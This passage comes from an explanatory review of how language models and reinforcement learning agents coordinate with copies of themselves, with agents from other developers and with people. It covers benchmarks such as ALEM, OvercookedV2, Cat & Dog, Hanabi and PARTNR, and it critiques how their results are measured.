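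ALEM also has a single difficulty setting, which Tessera and colleagues can change without altering the generated world, including the map and the sites for joint work. On Easy, an agent has 9 to 17 steps to finish a job that a teammate started, compared with 3 to 6 on Hard. Joint tasks on Hard are also more likely to need all three agents, and specialisation matters more. An agent attempting another role's job, such as a warrior making a pickaxe, succeeds 70% of the time on Easy and 10% on Hard. This design avoids the main problem with the levels in Collab-Overcooked, where harder recipes are also longer. But the setting changes several conditions together, so researchers can't tell which one causes a fall in the score.

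The table compares language models with three kinds of reference team. Each cell gives the percentage of base reward, then of coordination reward.

| Team | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 / 18.0 | 13.8 / 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 / 7.0 | 11.8 / 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 / 7.3 | 5.9 / 9.5 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.7 / 6.6 | 5.6 / 6.9 |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 21.0 / 22.0 | 13.6 / 17.6 |
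| Script with full information | 27.1 / 36.5 | 7.3 / 17.0 |
| Three people | 25.3 / 28.3 | 24.4 / 18.9 |

On Hard, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the coordination reward of agents that had practised the game for a billion steps, without any training on ALEM. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base reward of the language models at every difficulty, but on Hard it earned less than half as much coordination reward as Gemma 4 26B, which was much weaker at base tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 now have successors, but their results show that a model can earn a high base reward without earning a high coordination reward.

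GPT-5.4 scored low on coordination because its agents rarely completed the joint tasks that earn coordination reward. They still gave each other resources more often than any other team's agents did, about 49 times per game against 29 for Gemini's. Because agents choose how to spend their time, the low score could reflect their priorities as well as their ability.

### Removing communication

Tessera and colleagues then removed parts of the agents' program to see which reward would drop. Without messages, Gemini's coordination reward on Hard fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, but its base reward only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Gemma 4 31B's coordination reward fell from 8.8% to 3.8%, while its base reward rose slightly. Messages therefore helped mainly with the joint tasks, as one would expect if the two rewards measure different abilities.

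Reducing the models' reasoning had a broader effect. Gemini's coordination reward dropped to 9.7% and its base reward to 10.3%, and both of Gemma's rewards fell as well. Because both rewards fell, coordination alone can't explain the effect.

Gemini may have done better than Gemma because it discussed timing more often, which matters when two agents have to strike the same block in the same step. In a sample of messages classified by a language model, 36% of Gemini's discussed timing, against 22% of Gemma's. The prompts also make coordination easier by giving agents the exact number of teammates a visible target needs. Without these hints and the rules for joint work, Gemma's coordination reward was only 0.7%.

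### Why the difficulty setting hardly matters for most models

The average language model earned 6.1% of the total reward on Easy, 6.1% on Medium and 6.2% on Hard. Most models made little progress beyond the basic achievements at any difficulty, and a shorter deadline for finishing a teammate's job doesn't affect a team that never starts one. The similar scores therefore don't show that the models coped well with the harder settings.

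Suppose a team gets into position for a share q of the joint tasks and then succeeds with probability s, so it completes q × s of them. If a harder setting cuts s from 90% to 50%, a team with q = 80% drops from 72% to 40%, while a team with q = 5% drops from 4.5% to 2.5%, which would be hard to detect in 20 games.

The scoring also hides differences between teams, because each achievement counts only once per game. A team that fails several times to mine a block together before succeeding gets the same credit as one that succeeds on its first attempt.

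Stronger teams' scores did change with the difficulty setting. Agents trained for 100 million steps earned 20.0% of the coordination reward on Easy and 5.6% on Hard, while those trained for a billion steps earned 22.0% and 17.6%. Even Gemini's coordination score didn't decline steadily, though, and was highest on Medium, at 23.4%.

### The scripted and human teams

Tessera and colleagues wrote the script to find out how much of the reward a team could realistically get. It sees the whole world, including the requirements of every joint task, and controls all three players, so the players don't need to communicate. It still has to obey the rules of the game. It earned more than any other team on Easy but less total reward than Gemini on Hard, so it is a useful reference but not an upper limit.

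The script's results also show that the two rewards don't fully separate coordination from individual ability. Its base reward fell from 27.1% on Easy to 7.3% on Hard, although it had no coordination problem to solve. One likely reason is the penalty for doing another role's job. The script tries to equip every player with a stone pickaxe and a sword early on, and a player outside the right role needs an average of 1.4 attempts to make a tool on Easy and ten on Hard. So the difficulty setting affects base tasks as well, and a lower base score on Hard doesn't necessarily mean the agents are individually less capable.

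The human team consisted of three of the researchers, who shared a keyboard and talked freely. On Hard, they earned 22.1% of the total reward in 455 steps, with no deaths. Gemini earned 15.4% in games averaging more than 1,100 steps. Nearly all of the human advantage came from base tasks, since the coordination scores were close, at 18.9% for the humans and 17.5% for Gemini. But the humans played only one game at this setting, stopped it themselves after at most two hours, and had designed the benchmark. Their result shows that higher scores are possible, but it is weak evidence of how well people coordinate in general.

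### What else a solo control removes

An agent working alone can't misunderstand a partner, but it also doesn't have to write messages or keep track of a conversation, and it often takes fewer turns. A model could do worse in a team because it handles long conversations badly, even if it understands its partner perfectly. The gap between its solo and team scores would then measure more than coordination.

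Davidson and colleagues address one version of this objection, that the agents ran out of space in their context windows. This is unlikely, because the messages in the maze had a median length of under 100 tokens. A typical conversation therefore came to a few thousand tokens at most, far less than models of 2025 could read, although a short conversation can still be confusing.

Turn-taking is a bigger problem. The lone agent in the maze wrote out a complete path and could review it before submitting. The pair had to commit to one move at a time, and a step into a wall ended the attempt. Suppose that agents make a mistake on 5% of moves in both conditions, and that the review catches half of those mistakes. On an eight-move path, the lone agent would succeed 82% of the time (0.975⁸) and the pair 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The difference in format would therefore produce a gap of about 15 points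 even if coordination caused no mistakes.

Adding two conditions would separate these effects:

| Condition | What it adds | Did Davidson and colleagues run it? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole map, complete path | reading the maze and planning | yes |
| One agent, two half-maps, complete path | merging the maps | yes |
| One agent, two half-maps, one final move per turn | keeping track of the position, with no chance to revise | no |
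| Two agents, both half-maps each, agreement on every move | reaching agreement | no |
| Two agents, one half-map each, agreement on every move | exchanging information | yes |

The published gap includes everything in the last three rows. GPT-5's results limit the objection. Its pairs faced the same turns and messages and still solved nearly every maze, so the format doesn't make failure inevitable. But a weaker model might fail in it for reasons that have little to do with its partner.

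Sanzaru's solo control is closer to the team condition, because the lone agent also plays round by round. The lone agent got no hints, while the team got a few general ones about communicating. That difference probably didn't matter, since Luna's team won 40.7% of its games with or without the hints. When the prompt spelled out a procedure, the team won only 20.8%, mostly because it ran out of time more often.

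However, a lone agent avoids the delay between seeing and acting. On the harder Flashing Light puzzles, Luna won every game alone and none as a team. Alone, it could wait for the right colour and cut. The team had to predict the colour several messages ahead, which is harder even with perfect communication. The whole gap between solo and team results is relevant to deciding whether to divide a job between agents, but it overstates a model's weakness as a teammate because it includes the effect of the delay.

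Tessera and colleagues come closest to adding the missing conditions. They ran Gemma 4 31B in four versions of the same world, on the Hard setting, and compared only the base reward:

| Version | Base reward |
|---|---|
| One agent | 12.8% |
| Three agents, no roles or joint tasks | 11.4% |
| Three agents with roles | 10.1% |
| Full ALEM, with joint tasks | 7.3% |

The total drop is 43%, but the individual steps are too small to distinguish from chance. The last step may also come partly from agents choosing to spend time on joint tasks, which leaves less time for base ones, rather than from coordinating badly. When the researchers gave Gemma the rules and hints for joint tasks on Hard, its base reward fell from 10.1% to 7.3%, but its coordination reward rose from 0.7% to 8.8%, increasing its total reward.

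## Copies, strangers and people as partners

In most of the experiments described so far, every agent in a team ran the same model. In deployment, agents also have to work with other companies' agents and with people. An agent that does well with a copy of itself may do badly with these partners, because two copies can share habits that other partners lack.

### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself, to train or test it. Cross-play pairs agents from different developers or separate training runs. Zero-shot coordination means doing well in cross-play without joint training or earlier contact between the partners. The developers may agree in advance on a general method for building agents, but not on how to play a particular game.

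In a game with two roles, the cross-play score of agents i and j is the average over both ways of assigning the roles:

XP(i, j) = ½ × [J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²)]

Here πᵢ¹ is agent i's policy in role 1, and J is the pair's expected total reward. Agent i's self-play score is J(πᵢ¹, πᵢ²).

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on Cat & Dog, a game that shows how the two scores can differ. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

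Two agents that train together can settle on "on means cat" and score 10 every time. Another pair can settle on "on means dog" and do equally well. If they swap partners, every guess is wrong. Suppose that Bob reads Alice's signal as she intended with probability q. Signalling is then worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

on average, while removing the wall always leaves 5 points. Signalling is better only if q is above 75%. Nothing in the game favours either code, so with a stranger q is about 50% and the signal is worth nothing. The perfect self-play score came from a habit that a stranger has no reason to share.

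### Failing without a clash of conventions

Two agents can get a low cross-play score even when their conventions don't clash. Gessler and colleagues show this with the Button Game. Alice sees a pet and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N numbered bulbs. Whether the bulb's number is odd or even depends only on the pet, so Bob can always identify the pet, whichever button Alice prefers.

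The researchers trained ten pairs by reinforcement learning. The pairs succeeded when tested together (self-play) but often failed when their members were matched with partners from other pairs (cross-play), because each Bob had learned to respond only to the bulbs that his own Alice lit. When a Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he guessed correctly with every partner.

Unfamiliar situations also explain much of the loss in the original Overcooked-AI kitchens. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in each kitchen by ordinary self-play. They trained another ten the same way, but started episodes from a wide range of situations, including some that arose when different agents in the group played together. No agent trained with another from the group, so they couldn't develop shared conventions. The varied starts only made them familiar with situations a stranger might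 create.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Cross-play | Wider training: self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, the design that Collab-Overcooked extends, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8 (the scores in the table are rounded). Most of the original gap evidently had little to do with incompatible plans.

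The evidence is weaker for two other kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. Clashing strategies may still matter there. The extra starting situations also came from games among the same agents that later met in cross-play, so those partners were less unfamiliar than new ones would have been.

### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game was a poor test of coordination with strangers, and designed OvercookedV2 to replace it. The new game randomizes recipes and starting positions, so agents can't succeed by following a fixed script. It also limits each agent's view to a small area, so one agent needs information that the other has.

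The new kitchens come in three classes, each with a simple and a more complex version:

- In Grounded Coordination, only one agent can see the recipe, and its partner has to cook. The informed agent can press a button that displays the recipe to both, at a cost of 5 points. This is a longer version of Cat & Dog, with the button in place of the removable wall.
- In Demo Cook, there is no button. The informed agent can put the first ingredient in the pot, and its partner can infer the recipe from that.
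- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, the agents have no button and no shared code, but they learn whether each delivery was correct. They have to develop a convention during the game.

In the last class, for example, the informed agent might put an object on a certain counter, and the cook might guess that it stands for onion soup. If the delivery succeeds, both can keep using that signal, and if it fails, the cook can try another interpretation. They need this trial and error because no convention fixed in advance would work with every stranger.

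A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so total scores can be negative. In the simple version of the last class, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 145 points with their own partners and −81 in cross-play with others. Here, training on a wider range of situations raised the cross-play score only to −55.

### Writing a policy before the game

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported much better results from language models that write their policy as a program. Each run starts with the rules of the game, a workspace and a two-hour limit. The model writes code for both roles, tests it in self-play, and revises it. It can't access the code or results of any other run. The final program then plays without calling the language model again.

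The researchers made six independent runs with each model, wording the instructions differently each time, and paired the resulting programs. The table gives average cross-play scores between runs of the same model or method.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play training | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
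| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time protocol, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

Pairs of programs written by different models outscored the best earlier cross-play results across the tested versions of OvercookedV2 and the card game Yokai. The strongest pair combined programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Some mixed pairs still scored lower than the same programs did in self-play.

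The programs avoid relying on private codes. In one that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Grounded Coordination, the informed agent presses the recipe button when a new batch is due or when the cook adds the wrong ingredient. It also estimates how fast its partner works so it doesn't press too often. In another program, the informed agent first holds the right ingredient beside its supply as a hint. If the partner shows no sign of activity for long enough, the agent goes to the button instead.

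The instructions encouraged this caution by telling the models that their programs would play with independently written partners and that they should not rely on private conventions. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest self-play score, more capable models achieved higher self-play scores but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Greater ability therefore made it easier to write both cautious policies and ones that relied on private conventions, and the objective determined which kind the models wrote.

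The models might also have known the benchmark from their training data. To check, the researchers asked them about the six kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any and scored zero on questions about their floor plans and coordination problems. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six but couldn't draw any exactly. A model may have learned something it can't recall on request, so these answers don't establish how much the models knew about the benchmark.

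Two new kitchens provide better evidence. In cross-play there, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 points, and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 64 and 75. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored only 31 and 36, although their self-play scores of 90 and 80 were about as high as the models' or higher. The researchers had just designed these kitchens, so memorised solutions can't explain the models' advantage. A shared sense of what actions usually mean, learned from similar training text, may still have helped, as it helps people who meet for the first time.

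### Choosing each action during the game

Hayler and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with mostly older models. They distinguished between code agents, which write a policy beforehand, and text agents, which call the model each time they act.

In one game of Cat & Dog between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and recognised that neither meaning of the light was inherently better. It still chose to signal, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant the dog. It didn't consider ending the game for the half point, and the pair lost 10 points.

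Copies had trouble too. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points and ended 53% of their games with zero or less. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 points, mostly because it usually removed the wall. But when the prompt described its partner as an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. The model evidently acted as though its copy would share a convention that it didn't follow itself.

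More capable models weren't reliably better at this game. The small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think usually removed the wall, which is the best choice with a stranger. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 removed it more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2 did.

Hayler and colleagues report high failure rates for both GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast in seven of nine tasks. Their threshold for "high" is strict because they expect failure rates close to zero in such simple games. For example, the seven tasks include a ten-round version of Cat & Dog in which Grok failed only 4% of the time.

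The researchers then added a rule telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions, and both models scored the safe 5 points in every game of Cat & Dog. In the ten-round version, however, Grok's score fell from 96 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 83 to 50. The agents took the safe option in every round, although they had time to establish a code and use it for the rest of the game. A good partner has to judge whether there is time to build a convention or whether using one would be a gamble.

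### Why the two studies disagree

Hayler and colleagues' code agents also did badly, but they wrote their policies in a single reply and couldn't test them. They often tried to choose a convention by ordering the options, but disagreed about the order. Some matched "cat" with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "off". A German description could reverse the order of the animals, because *Hund* comes before *Katze* alphabetically.

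To test how much revision matters, Chirra and colleagues also asked models for policies in a single reply. The programs GPT-6 Astra wrote this way, without testing, still beat the strongest reinforcement learning method in nine of ten environments. Across three models, policies revised after testing beat single-reply policies in 25 of 30 comparisons. Better models and the chance to test therefore both seem to have contributed to the results.

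The studies also used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of writing a policy in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely removed the wall in Cat & Dog, but the untested programs it wrote for the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen averaged 130 points in cross-play. The safe choice is more attractive in the kitchen, where pressing the button deducts 5 points but helps to earn dishes worth 20 each. In Cat & Dog, removing the wall halves the prize.

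Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 as text agents, which choose their actions during play. The successful programs show that these models can anticipate many kinds of partner given two hours to prepare. Text agents, such as Alice and Bob in Collab-Overcooked, have to notice a misunderstanding as it develops, which is a different skill.

### Partners who adapt

A stranger may also change its behaviour in response to the agent. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies this with reinforcement learning agents in an Overcooked kitchen with three possible salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side, and the agents can't talk, so they have to settle on the same salad by watching each other.

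Agents trained by existing methods succeeded about 95% of the time with partners that always made the same salad. With partners that adapted, their success rate fell to between 35% and 56%. Each side often waited for the other to commit, so the agents' ability to follow a partner hurt them when the partner was also waiting.

NestRL trains agents in stages to avoid this. First-level agents train with partners that never change their salad, and learn to wait and follow. Second-level agents train with those followers, whose policies stay fixed, and learn to lead. The second-level agents committed first in 79.6% of episodes and succeeded in 82%, compared with 63% for the same kind of agent trained with inflexible partners. The staged training also improved the existing methods, raising one from 35% to 92%, so the gain didn't depend on the new agent's design.

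Training two adaptive agents together had the opposite effect. The agents succeeded every time with the partner they had trained with, but only 18.75% of the time with partners from other training runs. Some pairs failed even though both agents had learned to make the same salad, which suggests that they relied on private signals about how to make it.

In a harder version, each partner could make only some of the recipes. The agents learned to pick up one ingredient and watch how the partner reacted before committing, so a single action could both advance the recipe and test what the partner could make. The partners in these tests were new, but they came from the same training procedure as the familiar ones, so they covered a narrow range of possible strangers.

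*CollabBench* (2026) tests language models with partners that have different personalities, played by DeepSeek-V3.1. One such partner is anxious and indecisive and sends many messages. Compared with ordinary partners, the partners with personalities raised the number of steps in a household task by 9.3% and lowered scores in Overcooked by 23.1%.

Those figures reflect the partner's personality as well as a failure to adapt, because a hesitant partner would slow down even an ideal teammate. A fair comparison would need the best score possible with each personality. Giving GPT-5.2 a description of its partner, along with the principles for scoring social behaviour, cut the household task from 67 steps to 61 in one role and from 63 to 60 in the other. In Overcooked, the same information raised the score in one role and slightly lowered it in the other.

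The benchmark also shows a drawback of training with copies. When Qwen2.5-7B trained by self-play without personalities, it became faster but gradually stopped communicating and treated the game as a single-player task. Its speed with a copy was therefore a poor predictor of how pleasant or informative it would be as a partner.

### Conventions that people use

Agents from independent runs of one method can agree with each other and still play in a way that no person would understand. Chirra and colleagues show this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own and share information through a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25. The table gives average scores with three kinds of partner.

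| Agent | Another run of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot that follows a human playing guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with extra randomness in training | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, with the guide | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

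The reinforcement learning agents score nearly perfectly in cross-play with one another but fail almost completely with the bot that follows the guide. Claude Fable 5.1's programs score lower among themselves but do much better with partners that use human conventions. Reading the guide improves their results with the bot that follows it, but not with the bots trained on human games. Human conventions vary, so an agent still needs to know which ones its partner uses.

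The bot in the last row combines the two approaches. It is a neural network that trains by self-play but also receives a penalty when its moves differ from those of a program based on the guide. It plays nearly as well as the reinforcement learning agents and learns conventions that other players understand. Chirra and colleagues caution that results with these bots are not evidence that an agent can work safely or effectively with people in real situations.

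### Working with people

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani et al., 2024), an older study from Meta, tested language models with people on a large scale. In it, 129 participants did household tasks in simulated homes, such as tidying toys or moving dishes. Participants worked alone, with another person who controlled a robot, or with a robot controlled by a Llama 3.1 model.

| Team | Success | Steps | Share of work done by the robot |
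|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | none |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

A human partner reduced the number of steps by 22%. Model partners increased it by 40% and 13%, although they took over some of the work. In the automated tests, two language-model agents also needed more steps than one (3,295 versus 2,519).

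People adapted to the models' mistakes, so the success rates don't show this problem. In the automated tests, two separately controlled agents running the 70B model completed only 73% of the tasks, even with error-free robot movements. If a benchmark had measured only success with a human partner, the model's score would have partly reflected the person's corrections.

Chang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to poor coordination. Unnecessary actions can't account for much of it, because they made up 12% to 13% of the actions in teams with a model, compared with 9% for people working alone and 15% for two people working together. Response time may have mattered, since the smaller model produced answers 8.6 times as fast as the larger one and its teams finished sooner.

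Two studies from 2026 are more encouraging, though much smaller. Biswas and colleagues had 25 people make salads with two kinds of agent. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE, the strongest existing method. The success rate tended to rise over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. Participants also rated NestRL more adaptive.

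In the user study for *CollabBench*, 15 people did household tasks with the original Qwen2.5-7B and two trained versions of it. Both trained versions needed fewer steps than the original. Participants preferred the one whose training also rewarded helpful and sympathetic behaviour, and described the other as efficient but cold. The fastest agent may therefore not be the one people prefer to work with.

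Neither study had people do the tasks alone, so neither shows whether newer agents have overcome the slowdown in PARTNR. That comparison would be impossible in the salad kitchen, because one player can't reach all the ingredients. The agents were also small trained networks and an old 7-billion-parameter model. None of the three studies paired people with a leading language model of 2026.

### What testing with copies leaves out

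The Collab-Overcooked results in the main table pair every model with itself. Suppose that two models, X and Y, both score 70% that way, but their mixed pairs do not:

| | X as Alice | Y as Alice |
|---|---|---|
| X as Bob | 70% | 68% |
| Y as Bob | 30% | 70% |

In this made-up example, Y gives instructions that only Y can follow. It might leave out the same step every time, and its copy might always fill it in. Both models would get the same score in self-play, so the fault would stay hidden. The usual cross-play average would be 49%, from which researchers could tell that there is a problem but not that it appears only when Y is the chef. When roles are unequal, researchers should therefore report a separate score for each assignment of models to roles.

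Private habits probably matter less in this kitchen than in Cat & Dog, because Alice and Bob can use ordinary language, their prompts already divide the work, and both see the whole kitchen. But differences in phrasing, pace and willingness to correct a partner could still affect the result. In the split maze, a single opening message from a stronger model changed how two weaker agents performed.

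With ten models, testing every combination means 100 arrangements of Alice and Bob, compared with ten if each model plays only with a copy of itself. Ten attempts at each of the 30 recipes would then take 30,000 episodes instead of 3,000. A smaller test could pair each model with a few fixed partners. One scripted Alice could carry out requests literally, which would show whether Bob's requests are complete. Another could work slowly, and a third could sometimes make a mistake that Bob has to notice, to show whether he adjusts.

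Scripted partners can't replace human ones, who may misread a request, change their minds or take over when the agent is too slow. The human pairs in Collab-Overcooked show that people can complete the recipes together, but their scores don't predict how well a person would cook with one of the models.
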